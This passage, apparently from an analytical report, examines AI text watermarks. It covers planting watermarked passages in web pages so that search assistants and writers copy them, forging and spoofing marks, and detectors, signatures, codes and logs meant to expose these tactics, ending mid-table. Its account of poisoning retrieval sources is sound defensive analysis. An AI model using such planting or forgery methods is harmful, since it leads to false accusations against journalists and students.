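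Anthropic doesn't disclose how Claude's watermark handles repeated windows. It says the mark "only applies to words Claude chooses", which would fit either version, because a model that copies text has almost no choice of words. In Desyatirikov's tests of Claude Fable 5.1, the share of answers naming the model's favourite fruit varied by up to 57 percentage points between numbers that Claude assembled, but by only 10 points between numbers it copied. A record that includes the prompt would explain this difference. However, an unmarked Qwen model showed nearly the same difference, 59 points against 10, so the test doesn't show whether Claude's watermark uses such a record.

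Masking can't stop a replay. It prevents a watermarked model from adding a mark to words it copies, but the words of a planted passage already have their watermark scores. Masking does make context de-duplication less harmful to detection, because if the sampler never applies its mark after a window from the prompt, a detector can ignore those positions without losing any signal that the model added.

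### Finding a marked passage without the context

An outside detector can't identify which sequences were already in the model's context, but it may be able to locate the watermarked part of a text. A single marked paragraph in an otherwise unmarked article suggests a quotation or an insertion, whereas an even signal throughout suggests that the watermarked model wrote the whole article.

TextSeal's detector is designed to find such regions. It ranks windows of text by their raw scores and calculates exact p-values for the highest-scoring ones. A small language model estimates how freely each word could vary, and the detector gives more weight to words that could vary more. It then takes the window with the strongest evidence, sets its scores to zero and searches the rest again, up to five times.

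The detector then corrects the p-value for the number of windows it searched. If the best of the 960 windows in a 12,000-token document has a p-value of 10⁻⁸, the detector multiplies it by 960, and then by 3 because it also runs a whole-text test and a test for several regions. The result, about 3 × 10⁻⁵, is still strong evidence. The test for several regions needs a much larger correction because there are so many ways to combine windows.

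Sander and colleagues give a rule of thumb for when the benefit of the search outweighs this penalty. Suppose a document of n tokens contains w marked tokens in y pieces, and μ is the average score of a marked token. The benefit outweighs the penalty when w(μ − 1)² is greater than about y log₁₀ n. For 400 marked tokens with μ = 1.2 in an 8,000-token document, the left side is 16, and the right side is about 12 for three pieces and 20 for five. This fits their experiment, where the search failed only at five pieces. By the same rule, 800 marked tokens in five pieces would be detectable in a document of 100,000 tokens.

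The edges of a flagged region are less certain than its existence. TextSeal's grid guarantees only that some window covers at least half of any sufficiently long marked region. Once the whole document has tested positive, the detector drops the corrections and highlights individual sentences using a moving average of the scores. The highlights show an editor where to look, but they have no per-sentence error rate, so a highlighted sentence shouldn't count as a separate positive result.

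Other schemes may be harder to search this way. SynthID-Text can be tested with a trained classifier, but Sander and colleagues found that the classifier's accuracy fell sharply on unfamiliar kinds of text. Its output also isn't a p-value, so an operator couldn't correct it for testing thousands of windows. Sander and colleagues used a plain z-test instead. Pan and colleagues also warn that their search method, WaterSeeker, may perform worse on very short or weakly marked passages. A watermark like OpenAI's would give a 157-token quotation an average z-score of only about 2.5.

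*Efficiently Identifying Watermarked Segments in Mixed-Source Texts* (2024) treats detecting watermarked text and locating it as separate tasks, with a different method for each. This suits an editor investigating a journalist's article, who first needs to know whether it contains any marked text, and then whether the marked part is the journalist's own prose or something she quoted.

After finding a marked passage, the operator can remove it and score the rest. Suppose the journalist's article has 1,000 tokens, including 157 copied from the planted page. If she wrote the rest herself, the remaining 843 tokens have an expected z-score of 0. If a watermarked model had written the whole article with 60% green tokens, those 843 would still score about 23. This comparison needs no search logs, but it can't show whether she copied the passage or asked Claude for a single paragraph, because both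 leave the same pattern.

### Matching a passage to its source

To distinguish these cases, an investigator has to find out where the passage came from. They can first check the article for quotation marks or links and, if there are none, search the web for distinctive phrases from the passage. Names and stock expressions are poor search terms because many pages share them, but an identical run of 20 or 30 freely worded tokens is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

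A match shows that two texts are related, but not which came first. A student could publish his Claude-written essay on a blog and then claim to have copied it from there. A website could also have copied the journalist's article after it appeared. So the investigator needs a date from an independent source, such as a web archive copy from before the article was written. A search can also miss planted text, because the page may have changed or disappeared and search engines don't index every comment.

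Searching only the pages an assistant cites can miss the source, because assistants often draw on search results they don't cite. Failing to find a public source is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Finding an earlier copy is much better evidence, but it clears the journalist only of having used Claude, not of plagiarism if she presented the passage as her own.

### What RAG and agent operators can do

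The operator of a search assistant or agent can collect the missing evidence before anyone makes an accusation, and could start by testing sources for watermarks when they arrive. This requires a detector for each company's mark, and so far the companies restrict access to them. An operator with access should test the whole page before splitting it into chunks. A 110-token chunk with OpenAI's mark would have an average z-score of about 2, while a fully marked page of 2,000 tokens would average about 9. If the page contains only one planted comment, the operator would need to search for marked regions instead.

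A positive watermark test is a reason to label a page rather than discard it. Much watermarked text will be accurate and published in good faith, and if software discarded every page that tested positive, an attacker could get a page excluded by posting watermarked comments on it. If the page is labeled instead, the assistant can still use its facts, while the assistant's software checks that the answer doesn't repeat long stretches of the page's wording without attribution.

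Keeping a record of sources is useful even without a detector. For each passage, the system can store the address, the time of retrieval and the exact text it gave the model. An agent's record should also show which tool returned the text and, if another model wrote it, which one. If a coordinating agent copies three paragraphs from a helper that runs on Claude, anyone with the record can trace a later positive result to the helper's text.

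The labels have to stay with the text when it moves. Agents often delete old tool responses to make room in the context, or save passages to memory and read them again weeks later. If the log contains only the final context, a sentence copied into the agent's notes early on will look like the agent's own writing. The log should therefore cover the whole task and any stored text the agent used.

Once the answer is finished, ordinary software can compare it with the record and find every run of shared tokens. The operator doesn't need a key for this, or even to know whether the source has a watermark. It can put long runs in quotation marks and link each one to its page. Unlike a private log, quotation marks stay in the text when someone copies it. If the journalist pastes the answer into her article with the quotation marks intact, her editor can see that the quoted sentences come from the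 local-history page.

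## Can tampering tests, signatures or coded watermarks expose planted text?

Researchers have designed several methods to distinguish a watermarked model's real output from forged or altered text. These methods detect many forgeries and some edits, but an unedited planted passage still passes as genuine because the watermarked model wrote every word of it. To show that such a passage was copied, the provider has to know when or for whom its model wrote it, which it can record in the watermark or in a log of outputs.

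### Traces that forgers leave

A forger who has learned a watermark from samples knows which tokens are green only when the preceding words appeared in those samples. The forger's green tokens therefore cluster after common word sequences, and after rare ones the forger has to guess. The genuine sampler has the key, so it can favour green tokens after any sequence. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* presents a test based on this difference, with the null hypothesis that the text is genuinely watermarked.

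The test looks up how often each token and its hash window occur together in a large collection of web text, then calculates the correlation between that frequency and the token's colour. Genuine text can show some correlation too, because common sequences are often predictable and the watermark has little effect on them. To allow for this, the provider gives its own model the first 25 tokens of the suspect text, has it write a new continuation, and compares the two:

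z = (S₁ − S₂) / √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

S₁ is the correlation in the n₁ remaining tokens of the suspect text, and S₂ is the correlation in the n₂ tokens of the new continuation. With 1,000 tokens in each, the difference between S₁ and S₂ must be about 0.12 to be significant at the 1% level. With 250 tokens in each, it must be about 0.23.

The researchers tried the test on two kinds of forger, one that counts tokens and one that fine-tunes a model on watermarked text. The table gives the share of forgeries the test detected at a false-positive rate of 1%.

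| Forger and window length | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token counts, h = 1 | 62% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Token counts, h = 2 | 16% | 37% | 73% | 91% |
| Token counts, h = 3 (stronger mark) | 47% | 85% | 99% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning, h = 1 | 48% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning, h = 2 | 57% | 91% | 100% | 100% |

The researchers made the longer texts by joining outputs of 50 to 400 tokens. A provider would also need several texts from the same source, since a single forged answer has a good chance of escaping detection. The researchers warn that forgers who adapt their guesses as they learn might not leave these traces.

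The null hypothesis is true for a planted passage, so the test would call it a forgery about 1% of the time, however long it is. The error rate also held for watermarked text that people had edited, so the test doesn't expose piggyback edits either. A provider that runs it on the journalist's article about the old bridge might learn that nobody forged the watermark, but the result wouldn't show whether she used Claude or copied from a page.

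### A detector with two keys

*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a provider watermark text with two keys, publish a detector for one and keep the other secret. The sampler chooses between the keys at random for each token. Someone who uses the public detector to steer a forgery can raise only the public score, and the provider can see the imbalance between the two scores.

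The imbalance statistic is

T = S_pub − S_priv = Σ dₜ,

where dₜ is the difference between token t's scores under the public and the private key. In untampered text, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The test therefore flips the signs of the differences at random 50,000 times and counts how often the new total is at least as high as T. If a text had only ten tokens and all ten differences were positive, just one of the 1,024 possible sign patterns would give so high a total, and the p-value would be about 0.001. In genuine text, typically about half of the patterns do.

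The provider first tests the two scores combined, and checks for forgery only if it detects a watermark. Milis and colleagues tried to forge the watermark in human-written answers averaging 220 tokens. Their attacker could see the public score of every token. Each of the provider's tests had a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Forgery method | Fools the public detector | Passes the combined test | Share of those caught by the imbalance test | Succeeds overall |
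|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing 10% of words | 56% | 23% | 19% | 18% |
| Replacing 20% of words | 99% | 85% | 78% | 19% |
| Replacing 40% of words | 99.9% | 99.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Rewriting the whole text | 95% | 75% | 73% | 20% |
| Replacing words, but stopping early to avoid imbalance | 99.9% | 70% | 36% | 45% |

Light forging rarely raises the combined score enough, and heavy forging makes the imbalance obvious. An attacker who knows about the test can choose a level of forging between the two, which worked in 45% of cases. All of these attacks require detailed scores from the detector. When the detector returned only yes or no, at most about 1% of forgeries succeeded, even when the whole watermark was public.

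The imbalance test misses forgers who learn the watermark from samples, because they pick up both halves equally. With a two-token window, such attacks forged the mark onto most texts without unbalancing it. They succeeded at most 3% of the time with the three-token window used in the main experiments. The test also misses edits made without the detector, which weaken both halves alike, and copied passages, which keep the balance they had when the model wrote them. It wrongly flagged 0.17% of nearly 6,000 genuine texts as forged.

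A public half-detector would still let a planter check that a passage tests positive, and then whether the target assistant's answers do. But it would also let the assistant's operator screen pages before using them, and let a writer accused of using Claude test the pages she had read.

Milis and colleagues also tried giving the two keys windows of different lengths. If someone replaces a random tenth of the tokens, about 66% of the scores survive with a three-token window, but only 31% with a ten-token window. This gap can show that someone has reworded marked text, which might help identify an answer that a search assistant adapted from a planted page. But a person editing a Claude draft would produce the same gap, and the longer window weakened the combined test, so the researchers report the idea as a negative result.

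Rotating keys can also help identify forgeries. Milis and colleagues describe a scheme by Aremu and colleagues (2025) in which the provider switches keys at random between texts, so that a genuine text matches one key while a forgery learned from many samples matches several. However, an article that quotes two planted passages could also match two keys, and an operator might mistake it for a forgery.

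### Watermarks tied to meaning

Liu and colleagues, who gave the example of the award winner turned troublemaker, designed a watermark to counter piggyback edits. Its green list depends on the meaning of the whole text. A small model converts the meaning of an existing text into one green list for the entire vocabulary, and a language model then paraphrases the text, favouring words from that list. The detector recomputes the list from the text it receives, so it tests for the wrong words if an edit has changed the meaning.

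The small model's output must change little after harmless edits and a lot after harmful ones. Liu and colleagues trained it on sets of three texts: an original, a faithful paraphrase, and a version with its sentiment reversed or hate speech inserted. The goal was for it to produce similar lists for the original and the paraphrase, and a different list for the altered version.

The results are given as AUC, where 0.5 is chance. For news texts written with a Llama model, an ordinary green-list watermark had an AUC of 1.00 before editing, 0.99 after a sentiment reversal and 1.00 after the insertion of hate speech. The meaning-bound watermark's AUC fell from 0.98 to about 0.35 after either attack, so the attacked texts usually scored lower than unmarked ones. Across two models and two datasets, the AUC after a faithful paraphrase was between 0.67 and 0.81, so harmless rewording often hid the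 mark too.

These attacks changed the tone of a text or added abuse. A false date or figure changes the tone very little, and the experiments don't show whether the watermark would disappear from a text claiming that people have used computers for 700 years. The scheme also takes more computing, because the model must write each answer twice, first without the mark and then with it.

*A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (An, Liu and colleagues, 2025) follows up on the first design by training the small model directly on detection results. The reward rises when the detector finds the mark in marked text and in paraphrases of it, and falls when the mark is still detectable after the text's sentiment is reversed or hate speech is inserted. A model could earn much of this reward just by learning to recognise hate speech, so the researchers also penalise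 it when unmarked text, attacked or not, has an unusual share of green tokens. They report a better trade-off than in the first design, where resisting malicious edits had weakened ordinary detection.

An unedited copy keeps its meaning and therefore its mark. But if the journalist quotes three paragraphs about the bridge in an article on the town's economy, the detector derives its green list from the whole article, and the quoted words may no longer match it. That would protect her from a test of the whole text, but not from a detector that scores parts of the article separately. A search assistant's answer about the bridge alone would yield nearly the same list as the planted page. Because that list doesn't depend on word order, more of the mark might survive rephrasing than with a hash window. The experiments covered neither case, so these are inferences from the design.

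### Signatures that anyone can check

A digital signature is a number calculated from a message with a private key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce a valid one. Fairoze and colleagues (2025), summarised by Milis and colleagues, hide such signatures in a model's text. In the basic design, the model writes a stretch of text, the provider signs it, and the model's choice of next words encodes the signature.

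A valid signature proves that the provider's system signed those exact words, so forging one is practically impossible as long as the private key stays secret. But verification fails if someone changes either a signed word or a word that encodes part of the signature. A common type of signature has 512 bits, so encoding it takes many freely chosen words, all of which must survive. Milis and colleagues write that the known constructions either need an unbroken span of text to survive or are impractical for predictable text.

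A signature on one passage can remain valid after someone edits the rest of the document. The verifier should therefore show which words the signature covers. Otherwise, an attacker could add a false sentence after a signed paragraph and present the whole page as verified.

Planted text also keeps its signature if it is copied in full, and readers may trust a signature more than a statistical test. However, a search assistant would rarely repeat the whole signed span along with the words that encode the signature. A provider that relied only on signatures would get few false attributions from retrieved text, but it would miss generated text if a student changed a few words. If the signed message included a date, anyone could see how old the text was.

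### Codes for a time or product

A multi-bit watermark can hold a date without a full signature. *XMARK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) splits the message into two-bit blocks, each with four possible values. The preceding words determine which block the next token will help encode. Two keys then each divide the vocabulary into four parts. For each key, the sampler excludes the part whose number matches the block's value, and it boosts only the words that remain under both keys. For each block, the decoder looks for the part of the vocabulary that occurs least often.

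*Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark in which every token carries some information about every bit of the message. The key assigns each candidate word one binary digit per bit. Say the message is 0-1-0, and the digits are 0-1-1 for "grey" and 0-1-0 for "overcast". "Grey" matches the message in two places and "overcast" in all three, so the sampler gives "overcast" the larger boost. The decoder works out the digits of every word and takes a majority vote in each place. Out of 300 votes on one bit, 180 for "one" would give a p-value below 0.001, while 155 would give about 0.6 and leave the bit undecided.

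Short texts can't carry much information. Xu and colleagues correctly decoded 98.8% of the bits in an eight-bit message from 150 tokens of freely continued text, but only 75% when the text was a summary. With a 32-bit message in 150 tokens of free text, they correctly decoded 83% of the bits. If errors were independent, all 32 bits would be correct in only about two texts in a thousand. Gloaguen and colleagues used texts of 250 to 350 tokens for messages of up to 64 bits. When they replaced or deleted 10% of the words, almost no text still yielded its complete message under any of the schemes they compared.

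A quotation can therefore be long enough to cause a positive result but too short to decode. With a strong mark, about 100 copied tokens can make a 400-token answer test positive, but decoding a 32-bit code may require 300 or more copied tokens that are almost unchanged. The code is most useful when a person or an assistant has copied several whole paragraphs, and of little use when an answer contains only scattered phrases from a page.

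### Dating a passage in a disputed article

A provider's watermark might hold a 32-bit code, with 12 bits for the week (enough for 78 years), four for one of 16 products, and 16 for a checksum of the rest. In this example, an editor commissions the article about the bridge on 2 November 2026, and the finished version tests positive. The detector operator finds a marked passage of 320 tokens and decodes it separately. The checksum is valid, and the code gives the week of 17 August, 11 weeks before the article was commissioned.

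So the model wrote the passage at least ten weeks before the journalist received the assignment, which means she can't have asked Claude to draft it in November. She could still have generated it in August for some other purpose. An archived copy of the local-history page from September would make copying the more likely explanation, though it wouldn't show who generated the text on the page.

The same code would not have helped if the planter had posted the passage in the week she was writing. A code for the hour would narrow that window, and 20 bits are enough to cover more than a century. An old date still doesn't clear everyone, because a student can generate an essay in August and submit it in November.

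A session code could add another clue. If three marked passages in one article came from three sessions months apart, the writer probably collected them from different sources. If all three came from one session on the day she wrote the article, quotation is a less likely explanation. Attackers who redirect account codes could presumably falsify a date in the same way, so an investigator should compare the code with other records.

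### False messages and many keys

A decoder can extract a message from any text, watermarked or not. Gloaguen and colleagues criticise earlier studies for measuring accuracy only on text known to be watermarked. In the journalist's case, a random message would pass the 16-bit checksum about once in 65,000 attempts. Without a checksum, the decoder would always read some week and product from unmarked text, and the week might happen to be in August.

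P-values for individual bits can also mislead, because a message has many bits. If the threshold is 1% per bit, an unmarked text has a 27% chance of containing at least one bit that appears readable in a 32-bit message, and a 47% chance in a 64-bit message. XMark's own check for unmarked text missed only 6% of marked texts, but at a false-positive rate of 10%, which is far too high to support an accusation.

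The problem grows if each account has its own key and the detector tries them all. Fu and Russell (2025), in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, show that taking the best match among many keys produces more and more false detections. If each test has a false-positive rate α and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of K keys matches an unmarked text is

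1 − (1 − α)ᴷ.

With α at three in 100,000, this chance is about 3% for 1,000 accounts and 95% for 100,000. To bring the overall rate back to three in 100,000 with a million accounts, the provider would have to raise the threshold from z = 4 to about 6.5. If 60% of the copied tokens are green, a 400-token answer would then need about 160 copied tokens to test positive, instead of 99.

Fu and Russell's remedy uses some tokens for a common mark and others for the account's mark. A hash of the preceding tokens determines which mark each token carries. The detector tests the common mark once before looking for the best-matching account, so the number of accounts no longer affects the false-positive rate. If each mark gets half of the tokens, a text that would have scored 5.7 scores only 4 on the common mark.

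Even with this separation, the best-matching account may be the wrong one. A quotation may contain enough of the common mark to test positive but too little of the account's mark to identify anyone, and the search would still return the account that happened to score highest. The provider should require strong evidence for the account as well, and report that it can't identify one if that evidence is missing.

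Account codes can also be used to trace people through their writing. In Fu and Russell's example, someone has a model rephrase a text to hide their identity, but the watermark leads back to their account. They also suggest that the codes could help a provider find accounts that produce spam without monitoring every customer's requests. A code for the week and product reveals much less about a person and would be enough to date the passage about the bridge.

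### Searching the provider's own outputs

A provider could also keep its model's answers and search them for a disputed passage. Krishna and colleagues proposed this in 2023 as a way to detect paraphrased AI text. A match would show when the model wrote the words, for which account and in response to what request. The search could work for quotations too short to hold a readable code, if their wording was distinctive.

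Such a log could help with all three kinds of text. If someone had edited a genuine answer, the provider could compare it with the logged original and show which words had changed. If a long text tested positive but resembled nothing in a complete log, forgery would be a likely explanation. If the passage about the bridge turned up in a stranger's session from August, the log would support the journalist's account more precisely than a week code could.

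A missing entry is weak evidence unless the log is complete. Customers can delete conversations, contracts may forbid the provider from keeping them, and answers sold through another company's cloud service may never reach the provider's records. Keeping every answer would also create a large collection of private material that hackers could steal and courts could demand.

The provider could reduce this risk by storing dated fingerprints instead of text. It might hash every run of 20 tokens and keep only the hashes that end in a certain way, about a tenth of them. An exact 100-token quotation contains 81 runs, so the store should contain about eight of their hashes. Someone who obtained the fingerprints couldn't read the answers directly, but they could check whether the model had written a passage they already had. The method would fail if a search assistant had changed a word in every line,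 and stock phrases could match many unrelated answers.

| Defence | Forged text | Edited marked text | Unedited planted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for forgers' traces | Catches most forgeries by two tested methods, given 1,000–3,000 tokens | Treats it as genuine | Treats it as genuine |
| Two keys, one public | Catches many forgeries steered by detailed public scores; misses those learned from samples | Misses edits made without the detector | Treats it as genuine |
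| Watermark tied to meaning | Makes the green list harder to learn in one test | Usually loses the mark after reversed sentiment or inserted hate speech; factual edits untested | Accepts a complete copy; untested inside a longer text |
| Public signature | Rejects it unless the private key has leaked | Rejects altered spans but accepts untouched ones | Accepts it if the whole signed span survives |
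| Code for time, product or session | Can't show forgery by itself | A few edits may leave the code readable; changing 10% of words usually destroys it | Can show that the words are older than the document |
| Log of outputs | Contains no matching answer, if the log is complete | Shows the original wording | Shows when and for which account the model wrote it |

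## What does a positive result prove, and how should it be reported?

A positive result from a reliable detector is strong evidence that a text contains words chosen with the provider's key. It is much weaker evidence that the writer used the provider's model, because people and other AI systems can copy those words. That evidence gets weaker as more marked text circulates, and laboratory tests of the detector can't measure how much is circulating.

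### What providers claim

According to Anthropic, a positive result for its mark means only that Claude was "likely involved with the content at some point". The result doesn't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited, and it doesn't identify the user or establish who the author is. In its help article, Anthropic calls a detected mark "not fully conclusive", partly because people may excerpt marked text or combine it with other material. All of this applies to the article about the old bridge, because Claude was involved with the planted paragraphs, but at a stranger's request.

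Anthropic's explanation is easy to misread where it says that the key can answer the question "What is the likelihood this was partly written by Claude?" A p-value doesn't give that probability. To calculate it, the detector operator would also have to estimate how common texts partly written by Claude are among those tested.

When OpenAI announced new tools for checking images in May 2026, it said that "No single provenance technique is enough on its own", Indicator reported. An image file can carry both a watermark and signed information about its origin. Plain text loses the signed information when someone copies and pastes it, so an editor who suspects an article often has only the watermark as evidence.

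### A worked example with 1,000 essays

Suppose a university tests 1,000 essays, of which a watermarked model wrote 200. The detector flags 80% of these. Of the other 800 essays, 0.1% test positive by chance, and 2% test positive because they quote watermarked text. These figures are invented.

| Reason for the positive result | Calculation | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
| The model wrote the essay | 80% of 200 | 160 |
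| Chance | 0.1% of 800 | 0.8 |
| The essay quotes marked text | 2% of 800 | 16 |

The university gets about 177 positive results. If it concludes each time that the model wrote the essay, it is wrong in 16.8 cases, or 9.5%, and nearly all of these errors come from quotation. A positive result is 38 times as likely for an essay the model wrote as for any other, but it would be 800 times as likely if chance were the only source of error.

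The share of wrong accusations also depends on how many students cheat. If the model wrote only 20 of the 1,000 essays, the detector would find 16 of them and flag about 21 others, so more than half of the accusations would be wrong.

A stricter threshold barely helps. If the university lowers the accepted rate of chance errors from one in 1,000 to three in 100,000, the threshold rises from about z = 3.1 to z = 4, and chance errors almost disappear. But if the essays that quote the model score about as high as the essays it wrote, both groups lose roughly 40% of their positive results. The detector then flags 94 essays the model wrote and about nine that only quote the model, so 9.1% of the positives are still wrong.

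A much higher threshold can help if the mark is strong. If 60% of watermarked tokens are green, a 1,000-token essay written entirely by the model would score about 26, while one containing 200 copied tokens would score about 5. A threshold of 10 separates them, but it also misses a student who had the model write a third of the essay, which scores about 8.5. Someone planting text can also push an essay over this threshold by supplying a longer passage.

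The university can do better by removing passages in quotation marks before running the test. If 12 of the 16 quoting essays use quotation marks, only about 3% of the remaining positives would be wrong, and the detector would still find all 160 essays it found before.

The 2% in this example represents ordinary quotation. An attacker can aim for a much higher rate in a particular group. If 30 students have to write about the same bridge, and ten of them use a search assistant that quotes the planted page at length, all ten essays may test positive. Their teacher might see ten positives as proof of widespread cheating, although the planted page caused all of them.

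### What the EU Code requires

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed rules for detectors. The European Commission published this voluntary code on 10 June (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Companies that don't sign it must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that they do.

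Signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, even though detection may be less reliable at that length. They may therefore restrict the text detector to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, until better methods become standard. *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) points out that this creates an awkward incentive, because a provider with an unreliable detector has more reason to restrict access to it and may lose some of that control by improving it.

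Detection results must be easy to understand and show which technique was used. They can optionally show what proportion of the text is watermarked and where. On request, the provider must supply a digitally signed result with the time of the test, an identifier for the detector and a hash of the text. The hash changes if anyone alters a single character of the text.

The provider has to delete the submitted text as soon as the test ends. This protects confidential drafts, but the editor must therefore keep an exact copy of what she tested. Otherwise, nobody can repeat the test or check the hash.

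The Code also allows providers to log their models' outputs, which could show when Claude wrote a planted passage. Logging is optional and covers only outputs, and providers must let users control what is stored and for how long. The person who generated the passage might therefore be able to keep it out of the log.

By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together. They can agree on a standard way to send queries, put a publicly readable signal in the text that identifies the right detector, run a shared detector, or find an equivalent solution. An editor could then discover that one article carries two companies' marks. But each extra detector, like each extra key, adds another chance of a false positive. With 20 independent detectors, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, about 18% of unmarked texts would test positive on at least one.

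Like a public half-detector, a public signal would help both operators who screen pages and planters who check their passages.

### Would the Code's tests reveal planting?

Providers must assess how well their systems withstand "copying, removal, regeneration, and modification attacks". The Code doesn't define a copying attack, but moving marked text to a place where it misleads people would be a natural example. To measure success, providers have to check "marking integrity", meaning whether someone has tampered with a mark to misrepresent where content came from. This measure suits planted text less well, because a planted passage can misrepresent the origin of the document around it while its own mark remains intact.

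The required error-rate tests could also miss the problem. Providers must test their own marked content and other content, with texts of varied length and subject, but the Code doesn't specify how to classify a human-written article that includes 157 marked tokens. A positive result for that article is correct if the provider counts it as marked, but a false positive if the provider counts it as human writing. A provider that includes no such articles in its tests won't see the effect.

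Until recognised benchmarks exist, providers can use their own, choose which attacks are plausible enough to test, and decide whether to bring in outside experts. A provider could therefore follow the Code without checking what happens when another company's model reads its marked text. The Code also makes planting easier by requiring marks to survive cropping, word substitution and paraphrasing, because such marks are also more likely to survive in a search assistant's answer.

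### Would the evidence stand up in court?

US federal courts use the Daubert standard to decide whether to admit scientific evidence. Judges ask whether the method is testable, has passed peer review, has a known error rate, follows established standards and is generally accepted by experts. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) applies these criteria to three open-source watermarks. Tamim and Khan generated 30 marked texts with each watermark and used paraphrased human-written texts as unmarked controls.

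| Watermark | Marked texts detected | Controls flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Green list with a one-token window | 9 of 30 (30%) | 0 of 237 |
| Fixed green list | 5 of 30 (17%) | 0 of 237 |
| SynthID-Text, open-source version | 6 of 30 (20%) | 10 of 184 (5.4%) |

With the SynthID-Text figures, the university in the earlier example would correctly flag 40 essays and wrongly flag 43, even if nobody quoted marked text. One of the controls flagged in the study was a standard typing-test sentence.

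But this set-up is a poor guide to commercial detectors. The texts were only 50 tokens long, a quarter of the length at which the Code requires a watermark, and marked and unmarked texts scored almost the same. The detector returned "uncertain" for 24 of the 30 marked texts because their scores were so close to the threshold. Moving the threshold by 10% would have changed 93.6% of the verdicts. Tamim and Khan also used a public toolkit rather than Google's production system, which may have different settings.

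The absence of false positives for the other two watermarks isn't very informative either. With 237 controls, the true rate could be as high as 1.6%, about 500 times the nominal rate at a threshold of z = 4.

Tamim and Khan also had a model paraphrase the marked texts, making up to 15 attempts per text and keeping only versions close to the original in meaning. Paraphrasing prevented detection in every text where the detector had found a green-list mark, and in 58 of the 59 where it had found SynthID-Text. They conclude that all three watermarks are testable and peer-reviewed but lack a stable error rate and forensic standards.

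Tamim and Khan's scoring system shows the limits of checklists. The fixed green list scored 40 out of 60, just enough to be rated "conditionally forensic ready", although its detector had missed 25 of 30 marked texts. They report this as a finding and recommend that courts also look at how a method performs under attack.

Planted text creates a separate problem with the error-rate criterion. An expert witness could use tests on unwatermarked text to give an error rate for the claim that a passage carries Anthropic's watermark, but couldn't give one for the claim that the defendant used Claude. That second rate depends on how often people like the defendant encounter and copy watermarked text, and it will change as more of the web carries a watermark.

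### Allowing an inconclusive result

A detector limited to yes or no gives a verdict even when the evidence is weak. Delbianco and colleagues propose three results: "watermark supported", "not supported" and "inconclusive". Their method, conformal calibration, compares a text's score with the scores of texts known to be watermarked or unwatermarked. These texts should resemble the disputed one in length, language, subject and amount of editing.

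Suppose the provider has 499 unmarked and 499 marked calibration texts. Two of the unmarked texts score at least as high as the disputed text. Counting the disputed text itself, this gives a p-value of 3/500, or 0.6%. That is below the 1% risk the provider accepts of wrongly reporting a mark, so it can rule out "unmarked". Of the marked texts, 150 score no higher than the disputed text, which gives a p-value of 151/500, or about 30%. That is above the 10% risk the provider accepts of wrongly ruling out a mark, so "marked" remains possible and the result is "watermark supported".

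If 20 unmarked texts had scored as high, the p-value for the unmarked group would be 21/500, or 4.2%. Both explanations would then remain possible, and the result would be inconclusive. A score that fits neither group is also inconclusive, and the provider should then look for an unusual cause, such as the wrong software version or an attack.

This last outcome could help with planted text, although Delbianco and colleagues don't propose it for that purpose. With a strong mark, a 1,000-token article containing 157 copied tokens scores about 4, which is too high for an unmarked article but far below the score of about 26 for a fully marked one. If the provider had calibrated the detector on fully marked articles, the result would be inconclusive and someone would have to investigate. If a search assistant copied almost all of its answer from planted text, the result would still be "watermark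 supported".

That verdict would be correct, because the method tests only whether a text contains the mark. Delbianco and colleagues say that retrieval, quotation and mixed authorship break the link between the mark and the author. The error guarantee also assumes that the disputed text is like a random draw from the same source as the calibration texts. An attacker who chooses a passage to mislead the detector violates that assumption.

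The method was tested on simulated text with a simplified tournament watermark and a four-token window. With 10% of the tokens replaced in 200-token texts, the detector found support for a watermark in only 24% of the marked texts and was inconclusive for about two-thirds. At 3,200 tokens, it found support in 90%. A real watermark may be stronger than this simplified one, but the simulation shows that a text long enough for the Code to require a watermark can still be too short for a conclusive result.

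The choice of calibration texts mattered even more. When the simulated texts had 15% of their tokens replaced but the calibration texts were unedited, the detector wrongly reported "not supported" for at least 80% of marked texts, instead of the intended 10%. Articles are usually edited, so a provider that calibrates only on its model's raw output would often miss its own mark.

### When the explanation is wrong

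People can also receive a wrong explanation of a correct detection. The clearest examples involve Google's image detector, which shares the SynthID name with the text watermark but uses a different method.

On 7 October 2026, Google opened a public website that checks images and videos for marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. In *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) describes an entirely AI-generated picture of Donald Trump and another politician on a golf course with a McDonald's mascot. Google's chatbot, Gemini, wrongly classified it as a real photograph to which AI had added the mascot.

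Two weeks later, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's tool had classified five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who had posted them denied it, and Google updated the detector after the investigation. The denials don't prove that the detector was wrong, because someone else may have edited a picture before the politician received it. The phrase "made or edited" is also ambiguous, since it covers both an invented scene and a retouched photograph.

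Earlier disputes involved the check built into Gemini. In January, The Intercept (2026) got contradictory answers from it about an image the White House had posted. In July, *Warning* (Schenk, 2026) showed that Gemini repeated its result for the first file in a chat when users uploaded a second one. A real photograph could therefore appear to carry a watermark if the user had checked an artificial one first. Google told Schenk on 16 July that it had fixed the problem.

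These cases show why an editor should use the detector's own signed result instead of a chatbot's summary of it, but they don't measure how reliable text watermarks are.

### What a report should contain

Delbianco and colleagues say that a detection report should include technical details such as the detector version, the raw score, the p-values and whether the detector was calibrated for that kind of text. They say it must never present a score as "the probability that AI wrote this". Because watermarked text may have been planted, the report also needs to show where the mark is and what the investigator has done to find its source.

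A report on the bridge article might contain the following, if the copied passage has 157 scored tokens, 60% of them green.

| What to report | Bridge article |
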